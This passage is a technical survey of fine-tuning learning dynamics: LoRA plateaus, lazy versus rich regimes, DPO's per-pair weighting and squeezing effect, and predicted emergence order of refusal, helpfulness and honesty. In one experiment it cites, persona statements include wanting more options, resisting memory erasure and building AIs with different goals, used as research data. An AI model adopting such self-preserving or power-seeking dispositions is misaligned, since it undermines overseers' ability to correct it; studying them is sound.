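Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, treat the matrix case with a small starting scale. Their network has two pretrained layers that factorize one matrix perfectly, and LoRA has to adapt both so that the product matches a second matrix. The difference between the two matrices is a single mode that the pretrained network already uses. Gradient flow first turns the adapters towards this mode, then grows them until the loss is small. Both phases take a time proportional to

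$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\sigma\,\sigma_W},$$

apart from a term in the initial loss. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the required change and $\sigma_W$ the pretrained strength of the mode in whichever layer has more of it. The factor $\sigma_W$ appears because the error signal reaches one layer's adapter through the other layer's pretrained weights. A change of strength 1 to a mode with $\sigma_W=4$ should therefore take less time than a change of strength 3 to a mode with $\sigma_W=1$.

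The theorem covers a change of only one mode, so it cannot show that LoRA learns several modes one after another. For larger changes, Xu and colleagues prove convergence from a special initialization built from the singular vectors of the pretrained and target matrices. Constructing that initialization requires already knowing which directions the network has to learn.

### When better pretraining slows LoRA down

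A head start shortened the wait in the mode equation, but it can lengthen the wait for LoRA. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, study a target that depends on the input only through one direction, $\omega_\star$. The frozen model already contains $\mu\omega_\star$, where $\mu$ between 0 and 1 measures how good the pretraining was. The adapter adds $u\omega$, with $u$ near zero and $\omega$ a random direction that has almost no overlap $m$ with $\omega_\star$. In the linear case, up to a constant factor, the equations near the start are

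$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1-\mu)\,m - u, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = (1-\mu)\,u .$$

The term $-u$ appears because $\omega$ at first points almost entirely in wrong directions, so using it adds error. The remaining signal, $1-\mu$, has to overcome this effect. Both quantities eventually grow at the rate $\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+4(1-\mu)^2}-1\big)$, which is 0.207 for $\mu=0.5$ and 0.0099 for $\mu=0.9$. The better-pretrained model starts with a lower error but takes about 21 times as long to start improving.

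This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two models store prior knowledge in different places. In full fine-tuning, the prior knowledge is in the trainable weights, which multiply the gradient. In this LoRA model, it is in a frozen part, so it reduces the error that drives learning without amplifying the adapter's gradient. Xu and colleagues' network is an intermediate case, where frozen weights in one layer amplify the signal to the adapter in the other.

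For several common activation functions, the time the adapter takes to escape grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches 1. For some less common ones, the adapter never escapes at certain intermediate values of $\mu$. Squaring the labels early in training can reverse the pattern, so the escape time depends on the loss as well as on the pretraining.

Nwemadji and colleagues looked for the effect in a small vision transformer. They pretrained it on handwritten letters, saved three checkpoints and fine-tuned each with LoRA to classify clothing. Accuracy on letters rose from 87.5% to 91.1% to 93.3% over the checkpoints, while accuracy on clothing after 100 epochs of fine-tuning was 79.0%, 80.2% and 77.5%. In a second experiment, they pretrained on photographs of objects and fine-tuned on street numbers, and each later checkpoint did worse on the new task. These results agree with the direction the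 theory predicts, but accuracy after a fixed amount of training doesn't establish that the plateau was longer, because the later checkpoints might have features that suit the new task less well.

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) also finds a delay, in a model network that learns one task by ordinary training and the next through either LoRA or full fine-tuning. LoRA improves more slowly at first but reaches a similar error. In this version of LoRA, $A$ starts at zero instead of $B$, so training on the new task must first align $A$ with the relevant features. Raising the rank helped with the new task only up to five, the number of features in that task. An adapter may therefore delay every behaviour at once, and such a delay would not be evidence about the order in which they emerge.

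### Four regimes of fine-tuning

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse fine-tuning when a network has to change how it uses some inputs and learn to use others. They study the diagonal linear networks of Pesme and Flammarion, which have one coefficient per input. After pretraining, they keep the first layer of weights, reset the second to a fixed size and set the network's initial output to zero. Fine-tuning then finds the coefficients that fit the new data with the smallest total penalty. Each coefficient's penalty depends on a number $k$ left by pretraining.

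Differentiating the penalty twice gives $1/\sqrt{k+4u^2}$, and its reciprocal is the factor that sets the speed in the LoRA equation, with $k=\alpha^4$. So $\sqrt k$ plays the same role for each input as $\alpha^2$ does for LoRA. If both layers were tiny and equal in scale before pretraining, and the second layer is reset to zero, $\sqrt k$ is twice the size of the pretrained coefficient.

With uncorrelated inputs, this means that one network can be lazy for some inputs and rich for others at the same time. An input that had a pretrained coefficient of 1 has $\sqrt k = 2$, and a change of 1 is half complete at $t=0.33$, with no plateau. For an input that pretraining ignored, with $\sqrt k$ at one millionth, even a change of 3 is not half complete until $t=2.72$, so prior use affects the timing more here than the strength of the new signal does.

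Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes by how the network was initialised:

| Regime | Reuse of pretrained features | Preference for changing only a few features | Example of a start that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | None | Strong | Second layer larger than the first before pretraining, then reset to zero |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Strong | None | Very small weights, nearly all of them in the first layer |
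| Lazy, independent of pretraining | None | None | Very large weights before pretraining, or a large reset |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Partial | Partial | A balance between these extremes |

The last regime is a compromise because the network cannot fully combine a preference for few features with dependence on pretraining. The scale for the preference runs from 2 (absent) to 1 (complete), and the scale for the dependence runs from 0 (absent) to −1 (complete). The two numbers always add up to at least 1, so if the network depends completely on pretraining, the first number must be 2, meaning it has no preference for few features.

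One test of the theory's predictions used ResNet-18, an image classifier, pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others, with fifty random splits. Making the early layers smaller before pretraining improved accuracy on the new classes, as predicted, although the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. Fine-tuning also compressed the network's internal representation while keeping it aligned with the pretrained one, as expected in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime.

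The theory and these tests concern the solution at the end of training, not the shape of the loss curve. Resetting the output layer is also a poor match for preference optimization, which continues from the SFT model with that layer intact. The more useful result for assistants is that pretrained strength can differ between features, so a single answer to whether fine-tuning is lazy may average over very different cases.

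### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

A behaviour might also need a feature that the pretrained model lacks. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analyse a network that has already learned $m$ of the target's $m+1$ features. One spare neuron has tiny random weights, and the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones.

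In the mode equation, tiny weights change slowly. Here the spare neuron turns fastest, because its direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length, while the output weight adjusts at once to make use of it. In the limit, the $m$ pretrained neurons stay fixed and only the spare one moves. With unlimited data and perpendicular features, the overlap between the spare neuron and the missing feature is, with high probability, at least

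$$1 - e^{-c\,(t - Cm)} \quad\text{for } t \ge Cm,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. The guaranteed wait grows with the number of features already learned, and the approach after it is exponential. Boursier and Flammarion also show that the number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension, regardless of $m$. The same number would not be enough from random weights.

Until the new feature appears, the output weights of the old neurons compensate for its absence. A fine-tuned model might similarly imitate a new behaviour with features it already has, and later replace the imitation. An early rise in a score would then show only when the imitation appeared. This is speculation for language models. The proof also covers only one missing feature, so it does not establish the order in which several would appear.

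### What lazy fine-tuning would look like

In the lazy regime, the model's outputs depend almost linearly on the change in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Training then behaves like regression with a fixed measure of similarity between examples. This measure is the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$. Two examples are similar if a step that changes the output on one also changes it on the other. For squared loss and gradient flow, the outputs on the training examples follow $df/dt = K(y-f)$, where $y$ is the vector of targets.

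The kernel's modes are patterns across the training examples, not the singular modes of a weight matrix. The error along pattern $i$, which has eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. With eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the errors halve at $t=0.23$ and $t=0.69$ respectively. The eigenvalues fix the order in which the patterns are learned, and the error along each one falls fastest at the start.

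The training loss of a linearised model cannot drop in stages if the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as squared and logistic losses are. The loss is then also convex in the parameters, so it has no saddle points, and under gradient flow the rate at which it falls never increases. A behaviour score can still jump if many similar prompts cross the refusal threshold together.

Pretraining affects the order of learning by changing the kernel. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculate the kernel for a linear network after pretraining on unlimited data. Its eigenvalue is the same in every input direction except the one that the pretraining task used, where it is larger. In a two-layer network it is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the features changed in pretraining. If $\gamma=3$,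 lazy fine-tuning reduces errors along that direction about 3.2 times as fast as along the others, regardless of the size of the error.

The lazy regime also makes one of the earlier predictions less informative. In Nam and colleagues' model of skills, doubling the share of examples that call for a skill halves the time needed to learn it. The same is true of a lazy model if the skills' examples do not overlap, because a pattern's eigenvalue is proportional to its share of the data. Confirming the prediction would therefore support the idea that data frequency sets the order in which skills are learned, but it would not show that they are learned in stages.

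### How close language-model fine-tuning is to linear

Several groups have compared fine-tuned language models with their linear approximations, usually because the approximation takes less computation. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning changed the weights by no more than about 0.25% of their overall size on average, and LoRA by 0.19%. For changes this small, the relative error of the linear approximation was between 0.00001 and 0.001. But the starting model had already been trained on all the tasks together, so there was little left to learn in each run.

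Fine-tuning can also change one mode a lot while changing the matrix as a whole only slightly. A random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has a largest singular value about 1/32 of its overall size (the square root of its summed squared entries). If fine-tuning changed the matrix by 0.25% of its overall size and put all of that change into a single mode, that mode would be 8% as strong as the largest one.

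*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports approximation errors for larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 0.018 on SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative) and 0.0075 on a coin-flip task. For Llama-2-13B, it was 0.0008 on SST-2 and 0.0015 on the coin-flip task.

A less favourable picture comes from Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, using LoRA of rank 8 on SST-2 and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. They added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and compared each model with its linearised version:

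| Task and penalty | Distance moved by the weights | Divergence from the linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, penalty 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA, no penalty | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| SST-2, penalty 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2, no penalty | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. If it is in natural units and averaged over examples, 0.54 is about the gap between a 96% confident answer and a coin toss. Ordinary fine-tuning was therefore not close to linear on SST-2, despite the paper's title. Holding the model near its starting point barely reduced accuracy, so a nearly linear solution was available, but training without the penalty reached a different one. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues present linearity as an effect of the penalty, and they note that earlier work on fine-tuning with prompts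 found it only under certain conditions.

The accuracy of the linear prediction also depends on the size of the update. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested single steps in one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each aimed at changing the model's answer to a factual question. The prediction was accurate up to a step size of 0.01 and failed at 0.1. A full preference-optimization run takes many steps, and their sum may leave the linear region even if no single step does.

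*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, if the transformer is wide enough. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel of the language models it examined changed in size during fine-tuning but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. However, cosine similarity mostly reflects the strongest modes, so it can miss changes in weaker ones that a rare behaviour could depend on. For example, if a kernel has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and the smaller one rises to 10, the cosine similarity is still 0.996, although the network now learns the weaker pattern ten times as fast.

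Even pretraining looks linear over a short enough stretch. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) linearises language models with 150 million weights at checkpoints spaced a tenth of a run apart, and the linearised models reproduce the loss curve. The features can still change a great deal over the whole run, because the kernel is recomputed at each checkpoint. A good linear fit between neighbouring fine-tuning checkpoints would therefore not show that the entire run was lazy.

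LoRA allows a more direct test, which is to freeze $A$ during fine-tuning. At the standard start $B$ is zero, so the linear approximation trains only $B$. In the one-dimensional model, freezing $a$ at $\alpha$ gives $du/dt = \alpha^2(\delta-u)$, which has no plateau. The accelerating growth that ends a plateau needs both factors to move. If freezing $A$ left the refusal and honesty curves unchanged, that acceleration could not have shaped them. A second test is to vary the starting scale $\alpha$. Under gradient flow, halving $\alpha$ makes every change take four times as long in the lazy regime. Near the saddle it only adds about $0.69/\delta$ to each wait, which is 0.23 for a change of strength 3 and 0.69 for a change of strength 1. Adam would alter these numbers, so the experiment would need either plain gradient descent or a separate prediction for Adam.

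## What preference losses predict about the order of behaviours

Most of the results so far assume squared loss, which gives each singular mode a fixed target. DPO's logistic loss has no such target, and the gradient from each training pair shrinks as the model learns that pair. This difference in loss is enough to produce an order of learning, although not a staged one.

### The weight on each pair

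Write $z = \beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$ for the scaled margin, which measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\,\sigma(-z)\,\nabla_\theta z .$$

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han et al., 2026) calls the factor $\sigma(-z)$ the learning signal. It is one half for every pair at the first step, when the model and the reference are identical. It falls to 0.27 at $z=1$, 0.12 at $z=2$ and 0.05 at $z=3$.

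Suppose that a pair's margin responds to training with a constant sensitivity $\kappa$, as it roughly would in the lazy regime. Then $dz/dt = \kappa\,\sigma(-z)$, and the solution is

$$z + e^{z} = 1 + \kappa t .$$

The margin grows fastest at the start, so the loss causes no initial delay. If easy pairs have $\kappa=10$ and hard ones $\kappa=1$, the hard pairs reach $z=1$ at $t=2.7$. By then the easy pairs are at $z=3.2$ and their weight has fallen to 0.04, compared with 0.27 for the hard pairs. Training shifts gradually from easy pairs to hard ones, without a plateau or a saddle.

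Easy pairs keep contributing for longer when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.01$, the gap between the log-ratios must be ten times as large as at $\beta=0.1$ to lower the weight by the same amount. Qu and colleagues tracked the weight while training Llama-3-8B on the harmless and helpful halves of Anthropic's preference data. On both halves, the weight stayed high early on, then declined and levelled off. They also report the average of $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$ for a DPO run. If all pairs had the same margin, these averages would correspond to a weight of about 0.49 over the first 83 steps and 0.39 over the rest.

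The gradient's average norm nevertheless tripled, from 29.9 to 90.3, so the other factor, $\nabla_\theta z$, must have grown. Changing features could explain this. So could the softmax (which turns a model's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities), because the gradient of an answer's log-probability tends to grow as the answer becomes less likely. A shrinking weight therefore does not guarantee that learning slows.

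The weight applies to a whole preference pair, and the two answers in a pair can differ in several qualities. If the preferred answer is both better formatted and more honest, and learning the formatting alone raises $z$ to 3, the signal for honesty drops to about a tenth of its initial value before the model has learned anything about honesty. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, describe this problem in image generators and call it gradient domination. They also point out that DPO trains a quality in the wrong direction when the answer that wins overall is worse on that quality.

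### How a plateau can return

A wait can still come from the weights. Suppose that the margin depends on a product of two weights, $z = s\,ab$, with $a=b$ at the start, where $s$ is the strength of the preference signal. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2s\,z\,\sigma(-z).$$

The factor $z$ makes growth slow near zero, as in the mode equation. If two margins start at $z=0.000001$, the one with signal strength 3 reaches $z=1$ at $t=4.8$, and the one with signal strength 1 reaches it at $t=14.5$. The time to reach $z=1$ is about $\ln(1/z_0)/s$, where $z_0$ is the starting margin and $s$ is the signal strength. This is twice as long as under squared loss, because the weight in the preference loss starts at one half.

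*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses the same question in two-layer linear networks trained to choose between $K$ classes with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and next-token prediction. For $K=2$ and a special alignment of the starting weights, its equation is the one above with $s=1$. With more classes, the modes follow independent S-shaped curves only while all of them are small. After that, each mode affects the others, and learning slows exponentially as the outputs grow. With eight or more classes, some starting points lead the network towards a low-rank solution, where it stays for a long time before further modes develop. Networks that start from small random weights usually avoid this, because balanced classes give all modes equal strength and the modes grow together.

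With a softmax loss, the logarithmic wait therefore remains, but the modes no longer emerge independently in sequence. The wait matters for DPO only if training starts close to a saddle.

### Preference distinguishability

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) made an early attempt to predict which behaviours DPO learns fastest. For each persona, such as "subscribes to Buddhism", they used 500 statements that express it and 500 that contradict it. The model had to answer Yes or No when asked whether it would say each statement.

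Each statement gives a vector at the model's last hidden layer. Preference distinguishability is the distance between the average vector for statements that call for Yes, $\mu_+$, and the average for those that call for No, $\mu_-$. Im and Li write this distance as $d^{\Delta}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If only the unembedding layer $W_U$ is trainable (the last matrix, which turns hidden vectors into logits), then with high probability, after $t$ steps,

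$$\lVert W_U(t)-W_U(0)\rVert \le 6\,\beta'\,\eta\,t\,d^{\,\Delta-1/2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta' = \beta\sqrt d$. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so distances of 8 and 64 correspond to $\Delta=1/4$ and $\Delta=1/2$, and the bound is eight times larger for the second.

An upper bound on how fast the weights can change doesn't show that they reach that speed. A further theorem partly addresses this by showing that, if the statements of each kind are tightly clustered, the model's decision boundary turns towards the direction $\mu_+-\mu_-$ at a rate at least proportional to the distinguishability for a limited number of steps.

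The main test compared five personas in separate runs on Llama-2-7B. From least to most distinguishable, they were subscribing to average utilitarianism, being willing to build an AI with different goals, seeking to increase its options, not wanting its memory erased, and subscribing to Buddhism. The loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas. The same pattern held when Im and Li trained all the weights with AdamW and when they repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B.

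They also trained pairs of personas together. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two average vectors for behaviour $i$, and $\bar b$ the mean of these differences over all behaviours. The first DPO update is proportional to $\bar b$, and it helps behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular and have lengths 4 and 1, the update helps the first behaviour 16 times as much as the second. If the angle between them is instead 120 degrees, $\bar b\cdot b_2$ is negative, so the first update makes the second behaviour worse. In the experiments, the two personas' losses fell at clearly different rates in a pair with a large gap in priority and at similar rates in a pair with a small gap.

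The results support an order of learning but not stages. When only the unembedding layer is trained, the DPO loss is convex and has no saddle points, and the measured weight change grew linearly from the start. The theorems don't cover full fine-tuning or answers longer than one word. The personas don't include refusal, honesty or helpfulness, and recognising a statement is easier than behaving accordingly. A follow-up, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024), bounds the growth of the margins to guarantee accuracy on new pairs, but doesn't establish when actual behaviours emerge.

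### How one update changes other answers

Im and Li's priority calculation covers one update to one layer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a more general formula for how training on one example changes the model's answers to another. For a single token and a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\,\eta\; A(x_o)\;K(x_o,x_u)\;G(x_u).$$

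Here $x_u$ is the prompt in the update and $x_o$ is the prompt where we observe the effect. $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which sets the direction and size of the update. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which determines how the update on $x_u$ affects the logits for $x_o$. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, which depend on the current probabilities because probabilities must sum to one.

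SFT and DPO differ mainly in $G$. In SFT, $G$ is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. In DPO, it is approximately $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$ times a vector that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Two behaviours affect each other's timing through $K$. If refusing a weapons request and declining to guess a fact have similar internal representations, training on one also changes the other.

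Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. During SFT, paraphrases of the preferred answer first became more likely and later less likely, although the data never contained them. The models also became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the preferred answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations after SFT. If so, a model could become less truthful while it learns the form of a helpful answer.

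### The squeezing effect

During DPO, the preferred and rejected answers often both become less likely, even as the margin between them grows. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, it also takes probability away from other answers, and most of that probability goes to the answer that was already most likely.

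Suppose that four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and that training pushes down the last. One step of size 1 changes the logits by 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and −0.99, and the softmax turns these into new probabilities:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current favourite | 0.800 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
| Alternative | 0.150 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| Preferred | 0.040 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
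| Rejected | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability falls by 0.008, while the probabilities of the two tokens that the loss does not directly penalise fall by a combined 0.082. The preferred token ends with about half its original probability, but the ratio of its probability to the rejected token's rises from 4 to 11.

DPO also pushes the preferred token up, which the example leaves out. Where both answers follow the same prefix, this push cancels the effect on the favourite's logit. After the answers diverge, their tokens have different contexts, so the effects no longer cancel, and the push on the rejected answer can affect the preferred one through $K$. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the average log-probability of the tokens the model already ranked highest rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the log-probabilities of the other answers they tracked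 fell.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in multiclass logistic regression, so it does not depend on language or network depth. Developers can weaken it by adding an SFT term to the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes one such run. The reward of the rejected answers fell to −14.2 while that of the preferred answers stayed within 0.08 of zero, so nearly all of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely.

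A rising margin is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour has emerged, because what the model does depends on its most likely answer. Squeezing may speed up refusal if the most likely response to a harmful request is already a refusal. But if the most likely response to a factual question is a confident falsehood, pushing down a different wrong answer may strengthen that falsehood. Both predictions are extrapolations from the mechanism. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that DPO's updates depend heavily on the initial probabilities of the two answers.

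### Rare behaviours look delayed

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the same kernel approach to a whole behaviour. They define an alignment score as the probability that the model's answer belongs to some chosen set, such as safe answers. For a single decision with probability $p$ of an aligned answer, the change in the score is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(F_{\text{drive}}+F_{\text{rebound}}\big),$$

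where $F_{\text{drive}}$ is the pull of the training data and $F_{\text{rebound}}$ comes from the model's current distribution. The split into two forces holds for SFT, but the factor $p(1-p)$ applies to other losses too.

If training raises the log-odds of a behaviour at a constant rate of 1, then $dp/dt=p(1-p)$. A behaviour that starts at 10% reaches 50% at $t=2.2$, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches it at $t=6.9$. The second curve is flat, then steep, then flat, much like the curve of a singular mode, and the wait also grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting probability. But this model has no saddle point, and the log-odds rise linearly from the first step. An S-shaped refusal curve therefore cannot by itself confirm the linear-network theory.

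In longer answers, each token's contribution is also weighted by the probability of the words before it, so changes to the first few words tend to have the most effect. This favours behaviours that the model commits to in its opening words, as it usually does with refusal.

The rebound force opposes the current behaviour, and it is stronger when the model expresses that behaviour in few ways. In the simplest case, its size is proportional to the sum of squared probabilities of the aligned tokens, which is 1 for a single stock phrase and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones. A refusal habit built on one phrase could appear early and weaken when later batches favour compliance. Huang, Chen and Dong also found that after fine-tuning had eroded safety behaviour, models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Im and Li found that models trained with DPO were quicker to learn the opposite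 preferences. Earlier training can therefore help a model learn a behaviour faster than the behaviour's current frequency suggests.

### What changes under reinforcement learning

DPO can push towards an answer that the model would almost never give, because the answer is in the data. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model produces. Suppose a behaviour with probability $p$ earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and a plain policy gradient adjusts the behaviour's log-odds. They then rise at the rate $p(1-p)$, so $dp/dt = p^2(1-p)^2$. A behaviour that starts at 10% reaches 50% at $t=13$, but one that starts at 0.1% takes until $t=1{,}013$. With the constant push above, the rarer behaviour took only three times as long.

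Studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards agree that the starting point matters. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds that training first reinforces answers that are already likely and may reach unlikely ones later. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measures larger gradients on easy problems than on hard ones. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), whether an agent learned a new action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with that action. When this number was near the threshold for learning, the result depended on chance, so two rare behaviours could emerge in a different order from run to run.

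The spread of difficulty in the data can also create plateaus. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns to chain together steps it already knows how to perform. When problem lengths increased gradually, success on each length made the next one learnable and the reward rose smoothly. Large gaps between lengths produced long plateaus and sudden jumps. Language models trained to multiply numbers with various mixtures of digits showed a similar contrast. Because these jumps come from the training problems, a jump during RLHF need not involve a new singular mode.

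*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes an effect that is not specific to any behaviour. Hidden vectors for unrelated texts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. One part of the kernel depends only on this similarity. When the reward is positive, that part raises the sampled token more than any other in every context, so the model grows more confident in what it already does. The output layer also changed earliest relative to its total change, which makes Im and Li's single-layer theorem somewhat more relevant to the start of training, although Tomihari studied reinforcement learning, not DPO.

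### Five predictions

If staged learning theory carries over to preference optimization, five things should follow.

1. Each behaviour should have a wait before it appears. The log-odds of the behaviour should stay flat as well as its frequency, because a rare behaviour can look delayed while its log-odds rise steadily.

2. The order should follow from signal strength, frequency in the data and overlap with what the model already does. A behaviour should come earlier if its preferred and rejected answers are easier to tell apart, if more pairs concern it, or if the model is already close to it. The order should be stable across random seeds when these differences are large.

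3. Significant singular modes of the weight update should appear one by one. A behaviour that depends on a particular mode should change when that mode grows.

4. Waits should lengthen with the logarithm of one over the starting scale. In LoRA, under gradient flow and near the saddle, halving the starting size of $A$ should add about $1.4/s$ to the wait for a signal of strength $s$, twice the delay under squared loss. Full fine-tuning has no comparable scale to vary, since the pretrained weights are fixed.

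5. The staging should change with the optimizer. In a six-layer linear network, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that stochastic gradient descent keeps the stages but takes longer to learn each mode. Simplified Muon should remove them, at least with large batches. For Adam, the theory does not give a definite answer.

Some of these predictions are better tests of staged learning than others. The second also holds for lazy training, so confirming it would not show that learning is staged. A delay in the log-odds is better evidence, but under reinforcement learning, differences in difficulty could also cause one. The last three depend on how the weights develop and are harder to explain in other ways.

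### Why a behaviour need not be a mode

Im and Li's experiment provides an exact counterexample to matching each behaviour with its own mode. For a Yes-or-No answer, the gradient of the margin with respect to the unembedding layer is always a multiple of

$$(e_{\text{Yes}}-e_{\text{No}})\,g(x)^{\top},$$

where $g(x)$ is the hidden vector for the prompt and $e_{\text{Yes}}$ and $e_{\text{No}}$ pick out the rows for the two words. Every update has the same output direction, so under gradient descent the total change has only one singular mode, however many personas the data contain. The personas can still improve at different speeds, because their hidden vectors overlap with that mode to different degrees.

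Helpfulness probably depends on many modes, since relevance, correctness and layout could each depend on several. The directions for two behaviours also may not be perpendicular, whereas singular modes are perpendicular by definition. If refusal and helpfulness change the same matrix in partly opposite directions, its strongest modes will mix the two behaviours.

The number of modes may also depend on the optimiser. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input and seven output formats, showing it only some of the combinations. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank four that worked on the unseen combinations. Simplified Muon fitted the training data equally well but memorised the training combinations separately, with a much higher effective rank. To connect a behaviour to a mode, researchers would have to remove the mode from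 the update and check whether the behaviour disappears.

### The expected order of refusal, honesty and helpfulness

A behaviour can be said to arrive once it has undergone half of its eventual change during DPO. The theory suggests that refusal arrives first, helpfulness second and honesty last, provided the data contain enough safety pairs.

Refusal has the clearest signal because harmful prompts tend to share vocabulary and topics, the preferred and rejected answers usually differ from the first word onward, and the preferred answers resemble one another. Many SFT models already refuse some requests, so the behaviour is partly learned before DPO begins.

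The frequency of training examples works against refusal emerging first. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five widely used open DPO datasets, of which two are general, two focus on helpfulness, one focuses on code, and none is devoted to refusal or honesty. Suppose that the difference vectors for refusal and helpfulness are perpendicular and have lengths 4 and 1. If we weight Im and Li's first update by frequency, it favours refusal when safety pairs make up more than 1/17 of the data, or about 6%. Below that, helpfulness should lead. The lengths are invented, but the example shows how a change in the data mixture could reverse the order.

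Helpfulness should start improving early in training and continue improving until late. Length, layout and tone differ in a large share of preference pairs, so the win rate may begin to rise at the first steps, perhaps before refusal does. Correctness and completeness vary more from prompt to prompt and should take longer to learn. Part of refusal is also slow to learn, because a model has to learn which alarming-looking requests are harmless.

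Honesty has the weakest and least consistent signal. True and false answers can share the same style and nearly the same words, and what makes an answer false differs from question to question. Judges may also prefer a confident error to an honest admission of ignorance. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) offers some evidence that style competes with factual content during training. On pairs meant to teach facts, ordinary DPO left three models less accurate than continued pretraining alone, and the paper attributes this partly to gradients from style differences. In one of its datasets, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, so a model could learn to tell the answers apart by length without learning the facts.

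Several steps in this argument lack direct evidence:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| DPO lowers the loss faster on more distinguishable behaviours | Measured on persona statements |
| Refusal is more distinguishable than helpfulness or honesty | Conjecture |
| Changes to the opening words move a behaviour most | Derived to first order; not compared across these three behaviours |
| Earlier safety training speeds up later safety training | Measured for SFT; conjecture for DPO |
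| Style reduces the signal for honesty | Indirect evidence from factual pairs |
| A faster fall in loss brings the behaviour earlier | Conjecture; squeezing can break the link |

Where honesty falls in the order also depends on which kind is tested. Admitting ignorance often begins with a stock phrase, as refusal does, and could emerge almost as early if the data reward it. Resisting a user's mistaken opinion has no fixed wording and requires the model to compare the opinion with what it has learned, so it would probably emerge later. If both kinds emerged at the same time, that would count against the idea that behaviours with more distinct training signals emerge first.

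## Measurements of the weight update during post-training

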